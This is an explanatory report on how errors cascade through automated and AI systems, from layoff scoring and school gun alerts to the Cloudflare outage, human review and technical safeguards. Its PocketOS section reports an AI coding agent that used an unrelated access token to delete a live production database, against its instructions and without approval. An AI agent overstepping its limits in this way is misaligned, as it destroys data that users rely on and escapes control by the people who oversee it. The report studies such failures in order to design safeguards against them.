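Meta, by contrast, said that people, not AI, had made its layoff decisions. In May 2026 the company told nearly 8,000 employees, about 10% of its workforce, that they would lose their jobs. In July, 26 of them sued. CNA's *US judge won't block Meta from laying off workers* says this appears to be the first case against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs.

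The employees suing Meta have disabilities or took medical or family leave. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports their allegation that AI tools scored their productivity while they were away and that Meta used the scores to choose whom to cut. Their suit describes a system that tracked keystrokes, screen activity, emails and browsing history, according to *Meta To Proceed With Layoffs Despite AI Bias Claims* (Outlook Business). They also allege that Meta looked at how many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) each person used.

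Such a score could go wrong by counting leave as working time. Suppose an engineer completes 100 tasks a month but spends three of the last six months on leave. A program that averages over all six months gives a score of 50, below the 70 of a colleague who worked throughout and completed 70 tasks a month. Dividing by the months worked would fix this. The mistake resembles Robodebt's income averaging. Meta, however, denies using productivity metrics or token counts to choose anyone, according to The News International's *Can you prove AI fired you?* (2026).

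On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs for the group. He agreed with Meta that the workers had not shown "irreparable harm", because an arbitrator could later compensate them for lost pay, shares and insurance. He also cited a lack of evidence about how Meta had made its choices, saying that the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened". He did not decide whether their claims were true, and said he might reconsider if evidence emerged about whether and how Meta had used AI. He scheduled a further hearing for 24 August.

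Orrick treated four of the workers differently because their visas depended on their jobs. They might have only 60 days to find a new sponsor, and money could not make up for losing their legal status. Orrick told Meta to explain by 23 July why it had chosen each of them, according to Outlook Business's *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs*.

Two days before she gave birth, one woman learned that she was losing her job. Such cases would occur even if the selection was fair, because a company that cuts 10% of its staff without regard to leave will also cut about 10% of those on leave. A much higher rate among people on leave would suggest that absence had counted against them, but it would not show whether the cause was a program or the managers' own opinions. To find out which, the workers would need the scores, the lists that managers saw and any changes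 the managers made.

Meta holds those records, and the workers could no longer search for evidence after it cut off their access to its systems on 20 May, two months before the first layoffs took effect. It kept paying them in the meantime, so they did not lose everything at once through a single change of status, as Diallo did. In Australia, Uber has to show that it followed the deactivation code, which is how details of its rating rule became public. The Meta employees, by contrast, have to make their cases individually in private arbitration. Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents workers in such disputes, told The News International that even someone who proved that a system discriminated could not share the proof with colleagues.

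## When the next step affects safety or essential services

When an action is physical, or shuts down a service that others rely on, much of the harm can come before the people affected know about the error. A wrongly dismissed courier may get his job and pay back months later, but nobody can appeal a false gun alert before the police arrive. The mistake that sent undertrained recruits to ICE field offices carried a similar risk. Responders also tend to receive a short message without the evidence behind it, and they have good reason to act fast in case it is true.

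### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had a bag of Doritos with him when Omnilert, an AI system that searches the school's camera images for guns, flagged him. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched him, and found the bag of Doritos.

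Before then, Omnilert's monitoring team had looked at the image, judged that it showed a possible gun and forwarded it, according to The Baltimore Banner. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) starts with the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 the school system's director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police official who works with schools had reviewed the alert and cancelled it. But the principal had received it too, and at 7:17 she reported it to the school's police officer. Because it was after school hours, he called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

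The principal had not noticed the cancellation, according to findings by Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported in The Baltimore Banner. She had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image on her phone, which can make a user miss the cancellation text. Four students who sued in November 2026 say she overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. But their complaint also says she did not acknowledge the notice, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026), which would fit with her not having seen it. No court has ruled on the claims.

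Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the police, as did one of the three who cancelled it. Someone in the department therefore knew the alert had been cancelled before the precinct took the call, but the officers on their way to the school did not. In WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, several officers study the picture after the search and conclude that it looks more like a bag. The lawsuit alleges that the officers had the picture before they drew their guns.

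Cancelling an alert in Omnilert has no effect on a report that someone makes to the police by phone, and no safeguard linked the two. The school system says principals receive alerts only for awareness, but its spokesperson at first said that this principal had followed protocol by calling the officer. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts only to its security team. The Inspector General recommended that Baltimore County review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. If the precinct had called the safety office before sending officers, it would have caught the error even though the principal had missed the cancellation.

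Omnilert first said that the system had "operated as designed", as quoted in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. This fairly describes the software, which is supposed to find possible guns and ask people to check. But according to the complaint, the school district had also set it up to alert administrators and police before district staff had reviewed the image. After the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised to the students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

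The Inspector General found no racial bias, reasoning that the software does not use race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. Software that does not use race can still make more mistakes about some groups, as the lending model did, so a proper test would compare false alert rates between groups.

### False alarms and missed guns

Omnilert calls missing a real gun "the worst possible outcome", which gives it a reason to flag many harmless objects. Baltimore County staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The students' lawyer says there are 12 false alerts a day. Spread over the county's 9,500 cameras, that is about one per camera every two years, so a system that rarely errs on any one camera can still send staff false alarms every day.

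The rule for freezing bank accounts also applies here. Suppose an armed response to a harmless student does one-fiftieth as much harm as missing a real gun. Police should respond when the probability of a gun is above 1 / (1 + 50), or about 2%. If only 0.5% of alerts involve a real gun, police should not respond to an alert that nobody has reviewed. But checking a picture takes little effort, so staff should review every alert.

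Suppose the reviewers see 20,000 alerts, 100 of which show real guns. If they confirm 95% of the real guns and 5% of the harmless objects, they confirm 95 guns and 995 harmless objects, so a confirmed alert has about a 9% chance of being real. That is above the 2% threshold, so the police should respond, although they will usually find no gun. The 18,910 cancelled alerts include five real guns, or about one in 3,800. That is far below the threshold, so a cancelled alert does not justify sending armed officers.

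Those five guns are also a reason not to make cancellation final. A principal who sees something new should be able to reopen an alert, but the police need to know that trained staff cancelled it and why the caller disagrees.

Making the software more sensitive will not enable it to detect every gun. The same system failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. If a gun is not visible on camera, increasing the software's sensitivity only adds false alarms.

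Waiting for confirmation before acting works for payments but may be dangerous for alarms. A bank can hold a suspicious payment until the next working day, and if nobody confirms it, not paying is usually the safer choice. A gun alert is useless after a day and ignoring it could be fatal, so the check has to take minutes, as the review at Kenwood did. The first response can also be milder than an armed search. Staff could look at the live cameras again and keep students indoors while officers travel to the school. Dispatchers could send them the picture and tell them whether anyone has confirmed the alert.

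Milder responses also cause disruption. Weeks after the Kenwood incident, police went to Parkville High School because of another Omnilert alert. Staff moved students while officers searched, and no weapon was found (WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*).

### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare carries internet traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, much of its network returned error pages instead of those websites for about three hours. In a post-mortem published the same day, Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a file used by its machine-learning bot detector.

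The detector's model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers can block requests based on the score. The model needs a list of *features*, the traits of a request that it uses to make its prediction. A program rebuilds this list every few minutes and sends it to every machine in the network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on a database that the program reads. The program's query did not specify which part of the database to read, so it began to return duplicate entries. The list normally had about 60 features, but the new one had more than the 200 that the traffic software could load.

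The model did not err, but the newer version of the traffic software crashed on the oversized file, so visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers' blocking rules treated this as a bot's score and turned away real visitors. A program that reads a missing bank feed as a zero balance makes the same mistake of using a real value to mean "no data".

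The fault was hard to diagnose because the network kept recovering and failing again. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so the program sometimes produced good files and sometimes bad ones. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down as well. They had traced the problem to the file by 13:37 and restored an earlier version across the network by 14:30.

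Meanwhile the failure had spread to other Cloudflare products, including Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human. Cloudflare uses Turnstile on its own login page, so most customers could not log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings. The debugging software also slowed the network by collecting so much detail about each error. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard until about 15:30.

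Checking the file before every machine loaded it, with the previous file as a fallback, would have let bot detection continue with a list only a few minutes old. Cloudflare has good reason to send out new lists quickly, since attackers change their tactics, but loading each one on a test machine first would probably have exposed the crash with little delay. The company said it would check its own files as strictly as it checks input from users, and add more switches to turn off faulty features across the whole network.

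### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live database those companies rely on. Much of the public information about the incident comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post the company's founder, Crane, wrote while he was still in dispute with his hosting company, Railway.

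According to Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test environment when it found mismatched login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. A single command removed the live data and, as far as PocketOS could tell, the recent backups.

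The rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment service Stripe continued to bill them.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an action whether or not it reflects the actual cause. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is better evidence. It confirms that an agent used a stored token to delete a live volume. Crane says customers could not limit what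 a token could do, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but Railway had not made the choice clear.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway also recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April, and that neither Cursor nor Anthropic appeared to have commented on their part in the deletion.

A delay before the deletion took effect would have given someone time to cancel it. Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to cancel, but a command sent directly by a program took effect at once. This was dangerous even without AI. Eleven days earlier, a customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*), and a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour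 delay to these commands. Tighter permission limits would also have stopped the agent.

The PocketOS agent's instructions contained a rule against destructive commands, but no other software enforced it. The agent had not checked which environment the volume belonged to, and nobody had approved the deletion. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that software block an agent's next action when it lacks a required input, cannot verify something it is relying on, or has no approval for a high-impact step. In their simulated tests, this blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, while usability on authorised tasks was 75% to 92%. About one hazardous action in ten still got through, so a company would also need a way to undo deletions.

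### What "fail safe" means when stopping does harm

A *fail-safe* system switches to the least harmful state available when part of it fails. For a payment program, that usually means stopping, but stopping a service that people depend on may be the main harm. Designers therefore have to decide separately what each function should do when it has no reliable answer.

Cloudflare's products failed in different ways during the outage. Access, which controls logins to companies' internal software, refused most new logins but left existing sessions alone. Refusing logins during a failure is called *failing closed*, and it makes sense for Access because letting everyone in could expose private data. The email filter temporarily lost one source of information about senders but kept processing email, with less accurate spam detection. That was also reasonable, since a little extra spam does less harm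 than no email.

For bot detection, the best fallback was the last good file. If there had been none, the right choice would have depended on the website. A newspaper might let all traffic through, because a few hours of bots would harm it less than losing its readers. A bank might keep its site open but require an extra check at login. Saved data also becomes risky as it ages. A door system that uses yesterday's staff list during an outage avoids locking people out, but it may admit someone who was dismissed this morning.

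A school's gun detector is silent both when it is broken and when there are no guns, so staff can't tell which is the case. The detector should therefore warn staff when it stops working, so that they can watch the cameras themselves. It should not call the police just because it has lost its video feed.

At PocketOS, the safest response to doubt about a deletion was to keep the data, since storing an unneeded test volume for another two days costs little. But being able to undo a deletion within 48 hours may not keep a service running if the database goes offline as soon as someone orders the deletion. The rental desks also needed a way to work without the database. A copy of the next day's bookings, saved each evening with a different company, would have let them hand over most of the cars on Saturday morning.

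## Why human review often misses the error

People took part in many of the failures described so far. Moonwell's faulty price feed passed four rounds of approval, and 44% of the Michigan fraud findings that staff had worked on were wrong. To stop a cascade, a reviewer must see the output before the action takes effect, and must have enough time, evidence that does not come from the model, and the authority to overrule the model.

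Suppose the company in the invoice case had asked its bookkeeper to approve every payment. If the approval screen showed only the accounts software's record, the $487,000 would match the ledger, and nothing on the screen would reveal the misplaced decimal point. With 300 payments to approve before lunch, the bookkeeper would probably not open the original invoice, even if the screen linked to it. If the bookkeeper could add a comment but not block the payment, the money would leave anyway. If the bookkeeper only received a list of payments on Tuesday, it would come four days too late to stop this one.

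Real reviews have had the same gaps. Uber's reviewers could consider only five matters, HMRC's temporary staff suspended child benefit before anyone checked payroll records, and Andon Labs reviewed a dismissal that it had steered Luna towards. Boran points out in *When does human approval become merely decorative?* that a manager who approves a ranked list of people to dismiss has technically made a decision. Meta's statement that people made its layoff decisions could therefore be true even if software drew up the list, although no public evidence shows that software did.

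### How much time each flag gets

If a system raises 2,000 flags a day and each needs 15 minutes, reviewing them all takes 500 hours. Ten reviewers who each work seven hours have 70 hours between them, or about two minutes per flag. That is enough to read a summary, but not to phone a customer or ask for a payroll record. Reviewers short of time will therefore tend to skip the independent evidence and rely on the model's description of the case.

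Giving every flag 15 minutes would take 72 reviewers. If the ten reviewers spent that long on each flag, they would finish 280 a day and leave 1,720. After five days the backlog would be 8,600 flags, about a month's work. If the system acts automatically when a deadline passes, it will act on most of those flags before anyone has examined them.

Instant payments leave even less time for review. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes that a typical review takes six minutes and counts the alerts that expire before an analyst reaches them. Its standard stream of alerts would keep five analysts busy, so the three analysts in its half-capacity scenario could review at most about 60% of the alerts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that AI agents can also overload human oversight faster than people can step in.

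Hiring more reviewers reduces false alarms but can increase missed cases, because reviewers also dismiss some real threats. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security team whose analysts recognise 90% of real attacks. When they review every alert instead of about one in eight, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the same is true when a bank sets its threshold for freezing accounts.

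### Experiments on checking AI advice

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alert.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 online participants to choose job applicants for interview. They had four minutes per round to read five résumés and pick three. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two White and two from one other racial group, so anyone who picked three of these four had to favour one group. Without AI advice, participants favoured each group about equally often. When a simulated AI recommended only White applicants for high-status jobs, participants favoured White applicants about 90% of the time, and they favoured the other group about as strongly when the AI recommended only that group.

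Thinking poorly of the AI's advice did not fully protect people from its influence. In one condition, the choices of participants who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted by about 45 percentage points. The applicants were equally good, so the experiment is strong evidence that advice can decide a close call, but it did not test whether people would accept a plainly unsuitable applicant.

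In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped numbers and about 77% of the numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the task's definitions. Robodebt's income averaging was an error of this last kind, so a clerk who only checked the figures against tax records would have missed it.

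Half the participants had to enter the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion. They made fewer corrections than the other participants and accepted more wrong suggestions. They also made fewer unnecessary corrections, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. A company creates the same temptation to accept the model's output if it makes reviewers write a justification only when they disagree. Asking for a short reason either way would remove that temptation. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect in this experiment.

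Online participants have less at stake than people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic tasks from their own field. Expertise does not fully protect against the bias, though. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which experienced recruiters who received high-quality AI advice did worse than inexperienced ones, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

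### Overruling the wrong cases

Reviewers can also reject good advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. One group had no AI, another had an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and a third had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

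The professionals followed the fair and discriminatory AIs equally often, but neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. The discriminatory AI still changed the outcome, since participants who used it tended to favour men, while those without AI tended to favour women. Participants overruled the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

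*Selective disagreement* is when reviewers overrule the model in the wrong cases. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence from US courts, where judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and reviewers reverse 100 decisions. If they are right in 60 of those cases, they correct 60 errors and create 40 new ones, so the number of errors falls to 80. If they are right in only 40, it rises to 120. Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the reversals are right. An agency that reports only how often its staff reverse the model's decisions cannot tell these outcomes apart, because the rate is 10% in both.

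*Alert fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from handling many alerts that turn out to be harmless. If 1% of alerts are real, a reviewer who dismisses all of them is right 99% of the time. Automation bias can develop in the same way. If 98% of an agent's payments are correct, someone who approves every payment will rarely be wrong. People in both jobs come to see checking as a waste of time. A company can measure the problem by adding a few known errors to the queue, blocking them from taking effect, and counting how many its reviewers catch.

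### Where people improved on the algorithm

Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in a US county's child protection service. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of entering foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in these families than in the control group, although the teams did not investigate a larger share of families.

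The score summarised a family's history, and the teams' notes suggest that this gave them more time to consider the new allegation in light of that history. They did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. They saw the score before making a decision, could ignore it, and had information that the algorithm lacked. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but legal and practical constraints prevented a direct test. The result may not apply to someone who approves finished decisions, because these teams made the decisions themselves.

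The evidence on explanations is mixed. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit in an experiment on parole decisions. But Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

### When oversight rules protect a bad system

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that such rules can make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system causes harm, the agency can blame the caseworker who approved the result instead of the managers who chose the software. An organization can easily satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve". A right to request human review afterwards helps only people who know about it, and by then they may already have lost their income.

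The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias directly, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act requires AI providers only to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency. Awareness is probably not enough, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, then win public approval, before they use the algorithm. The child protection trial provides the kind of evidence they would need. Few agencies could run a trial that large, but most could test their reviewers on old cases with known outcomes. If the reviewers miss most of the errors, the agency should not count them as a safeguard.

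### Three ways to organise review

A company can have people approve every action, review only the cases in which the model is uncertain, or check a random sample afterwards. Suppose it takes 2,000 automated actions a day, of which 100 are wrong, and has ten reviewers whichever option it chooses. Assume the reviewers catch 30% of errors in a two-minute look and 80% in a 15-minute review.

| Design | Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors stopped in time |
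|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 2,000 | 100 | 30 |
| Review uncertain cases, good confidence scores | 280 | 60 | 48 |
| Review uncertain cases, poor confidence scores | 240 | 31 | 25 |
| Sample afterwards | 280 | 14 | 0 |

The row for poor scores follows the pattern Liu and colleagues found in gpt-6-sol, which made most of its mistakes with high confidence. With scores like these, reviewing only uncertain cases may stop fewer errors than quickly reviewing every case.

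When the AI's confidence scores are better, the evidence favours concentrating human review on uncertain cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy let the AI decide the claims it was confident about and sent the rest to people. Also showing those people the AI's prediction added almost nothing.

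Nobody would then see the AI's confident mistakes, so the company should also check a random sample of the confident cases. In the example with poor scores, reviewing the 240 uncertain cases takes 60 hours, which leaves time for 40 others. Those 40 would contain one or two errors a day on average. Checking them would stop few errors, but within a few weeks the company would learn that about 4% of the model's confident decisions were wrong.

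*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-benefit programme, also supports combining review of AI-flagged cases with ordinary review. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors, depending on how many errors the AI detected. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised this to between 25 and 27.

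Checking a sample of decisions afterwards is inexpensive and works at any scale, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this kind of oversight detects harm to individuals late. The delay is acceptable for a $40 refund that the company can correct the next day, but dismissals and benefit suspensions are serious enough that someone should examine each one properly beforehand. If there are too many to examine, the agency should start fewer cases, as HMRC did when it capped new enquiries at 50 a week.

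### Whether a second AI model can replace the reviewer

An AI reviewer could examine all 2,000 flags thoroughly, which would solve the shortage of time, but it would still need independent evidence. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written drafts, some of which contained one wrong figure, such as transposed digits or another company's number. It caught none of the errors when it could not look anything up. In tests on 25 faulty drafts at each level, it caught 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. In a related test, it corrected the figure in all 20 reviews in which it looked up a line that exposed the error.

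The experimenters also told the reviewer how common errors were. It checked more when the error rate was higher, but the increase was smaller than the time at stake justified. According to the instructions, each lookup took three minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours. Nine lookups therefore take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile once more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. A company can use the same calculation for human reviewers.

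AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers and found detection rates from under 3% to about 84%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93 because their errors were only partly correlated. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also add up when a company combines several reviewers.

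All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. Moonwell's missing multiplication, which Copilot did not flag, was also an omission. Any reviewer needs a list of what should be present, because reading only what is there may not reveal what is missing.

Human reviewers set a low standard for comparison. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Short training helped only modestly. The errors differed from Litvak's, so the figures are not directly comparable. The same paper describes AI agents that reviewed 72 student research projects. They reliably found technical and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context, so they could usefully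 assist human reviewers but not replace them.

An AI reviewer therefore seems best suited to checks against records, such as comparing a payment with the original invoice or a travel match with payroll data. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) investigates another use, where disagreement between an AI agent and a fraud model helps identify cases for a person to review. Most of the error-detection tests above used research papers or financial drafts, so they are weak evidence about decisions on benefits or dismissals. Until researchers test AI reviewers on such decisions, an agency would be safer letting them hold doubtful actions for a person to review than give final approval.

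## Technical limits that contain a cascade

Human reviewers miss many errors, so a company also needs limits that work before anyone has noticed a problem. These limits reduce *exposure*, the most harm a system can do before someone detects the error and stops it. For a program that repeats a wrong action at a steady rate:

loss = actions per minute × amount per action × (minutes to detect + minutes to stop)

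Suppose a faulty agent makes ten wrong payments of $500 a minute. Someone notices after 30 minutes and needs another five to shut it down. The company loses 10 × $500 × 35, or $175,000. If the payment software blocks payments beyond $20,000 an hour, the agent reaches the cap after four minutes, and the loss over those 35 minutes is $20,000. The cap should apply to any 60-minute period. If it resets on the hour, an agent that goes wrong at 1:45 can send $20,000 before two o'clock and another $20,000 just after.

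Faster detection helps less if shutting the agent down is slow. Even with an alert after five seconds, an agent with no cap would send more than $25,000 in the five minutes the shutdown takes. The formula also covers only direct losses, so it leaves out further harm, such as a lender cutting the company's credit line because its balance has fallen.

### Checks before the action

A *plausibility range* rejects values far from what is normal. In the invoice case, a rule that stopped any bill more than five times the supplier's usual amount would have caught the $487,000. It would not have caught $4,870 misread as $8,470, and it would also stop a genuine bill for a year's supplies. A narrower range catches more errors but also stops more genuine bills.

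A *second independent source* can reveal a plausible but wrong value, for example when software compares an invoice with the purchase order. The company has to maintain the extra source and decide what happens when the two disagree. The check doesn't work if both sources have the same origin, as CNBC's and Reuters' versions of the false tariff headline did.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested corroboration checks in a simulated market where language models traded. When every agent had to corroborate a fake headline, none acted on it. The headline still crashed the market in 80% to 100% of runs when a random quarter of 800 agents lacked the check, and in 88% of runs when half of 400 agents lacked it. About 200 agents were unprotected in each case, which suggests that protecting most traders is not enough if the rest can move the price by themselves. The check also made no difference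 when the simulation began with a sudden price change, because the agents were then reacting to prices, not news.

*Structured hand-offs* pass results between steps in fixed fields instead of free text. In *How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents*, Bulycheva and Schmedders (2026) recommend designing the sequence of steps first and using a language model only inside particular steps, each with a set output format and a fallback for uncertain outputs. In a contract review, for example, fixed rules identify the type of contract, a model extracts the key clauses into fields, further rules compare them with the firm's policy, and a lawyer signs off. The firm gives up some flexibility but can trace how it reached a recommendation.

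A fixed format does not catch a wrong value in the right field. Bulycheva and Schmedders repeat an example from the consultancy McKinsey, in which an agent records short-term debt as income, which distorts later credit scores and loan approvals. If each field also had to include a reference to the line of the document its value came from, the next step could check the value against that line.

*Abstention* means that an agent stops when it lacks something it needs. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared putting this rule in the agent's instructions with enforcing it through software that can block the agent's next action. The software used a separate model to check whether the user had approved an action. That model received the conversation but not the agent's reasoning, so a mistake in the reasoning could not directly affect the check.

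Written instructions made some models stop almost every time, even on authorised tasks. GPT-4o completed 79% of these tasks without the instructions and 4% with them, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 29% to 8%. With the software checks, GPT-4o completed 92% and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 79%. But GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models completed more authorised tasks with the written instructions than without them. There were only 24 authorised tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but GPT-4o's drop from 19 completed tasks to one is too large to be chance.

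Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say that when the software did not block a hazardous action, the agent had declined by itself and never called a tool. Fewer harmful actions may therefore have got through than the one in ten that the blocking rate implies. The software's main drawback is that someone has to decide which checks apply to each tool, which is manageable for a payroll agent with a few tools but much harder for one with hundreds.

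### Limits on what an action can do

*Narrow permissions* restrict an agent to the tools, accounts and recipients its job requires. They would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. But they interrupt work whenever an agent needs something new, which tempts people to grant broad access in advance. They also don't prevent wrong actions that fall within the agent's job. In the invoice case, for example, the $487,000 went to an approved supplier.

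Retrying a payment request can duplicate the payment. Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay a supplier $500. The bank pays, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives. The agent tries again, and the supplier receives a second $500. An operation is *idempotent* if repeating the same request has no further effect. To make the payment idempotent, the agent attaches a unique code to the request, and the bank stores the code with the result. If the agent retries with the same code, the bank returns the stored result without paying again.

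This safeguard takes little work to add, but it fails if the agent creates a new code for each attempt, as it might after a crash that wipes its memory. Basing the code on the invoice number avoids that. A cruder rule that rejects any second payment of the same amount to the same supplier would also block payment for a genuine repeat order.

*Amount caps* limit each action, and *rate caps* limit the total over time. A company needs both, because an agent limited to $5,000 per payment could still send $487,000 in 98 payments. Trading programs routinely split large orders into slices. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, therefore expects firms to check the original order, each slice and the running total, partly to catch a program stuck in a loop (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026).

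Caps can usefully limit requests and the number of people affected, as well as money. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that makes 10,000 unintended requests to another program. A limit of 100 requests per task would stop the loop after 1% of them. For benefit enquiries, the useful limit is on the number of people affected, as with HMRC's cap of 50 cases a week. Caps fail when they don't limit the combined total across systems. If an agent can pay through five systems that each allow $20,000 an hour, its real limit is $100,000 an hour.

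*Two-person approval* suits rare, large actions, because it takes up two people's time and delays the work. It works best when the two approvers check different evidence, since two people reading the same screen are likely to miss the same error. For example, one could compare the invoice with the purchase order while the other phones the supplier.

A *hold* is a deliberate delay between a decision and its effect, during which someone can challenge or cancel the decision. If every payment in the first example had been held for an hour, the company could have cancelled all 350 wrong payments after 35 minutes and lost nothing. With a 20-minute hold, the payments from the first 15 minutes would already have gone out, and the company would have lost $75,000. A hold therefore has to last longer than it usually takes to find and stop an error. It is useless if nobody checks for errors during it,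 or if the person affected does not know about the decision, as happened to the Uber courier Umair Ayyub.

### Catching an error already under way

In a *staged rollout*, a company tries a new system on a few cases before using it on all of them. This delays the benefits and may miss rare faults. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, a trial of 500 cases has a 39% chance of including an affected case, and a trial needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance. Even a large trial can miss a fault that affects a small group, as HMRC's pilot did with families in Northern Ireland.

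*Anomaly monitoring* looks for unusual behaviour while a system is running. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or alerts a person. An agent needs more monitoring when its actions have higher stakes or are harder to reverse, and when it has more freedom to choose tools and keep memories. An agent that transfers money or deletes records therefore needs much more monitoring than one that drafts website text. The report warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm people with alerts or miss serious failures.

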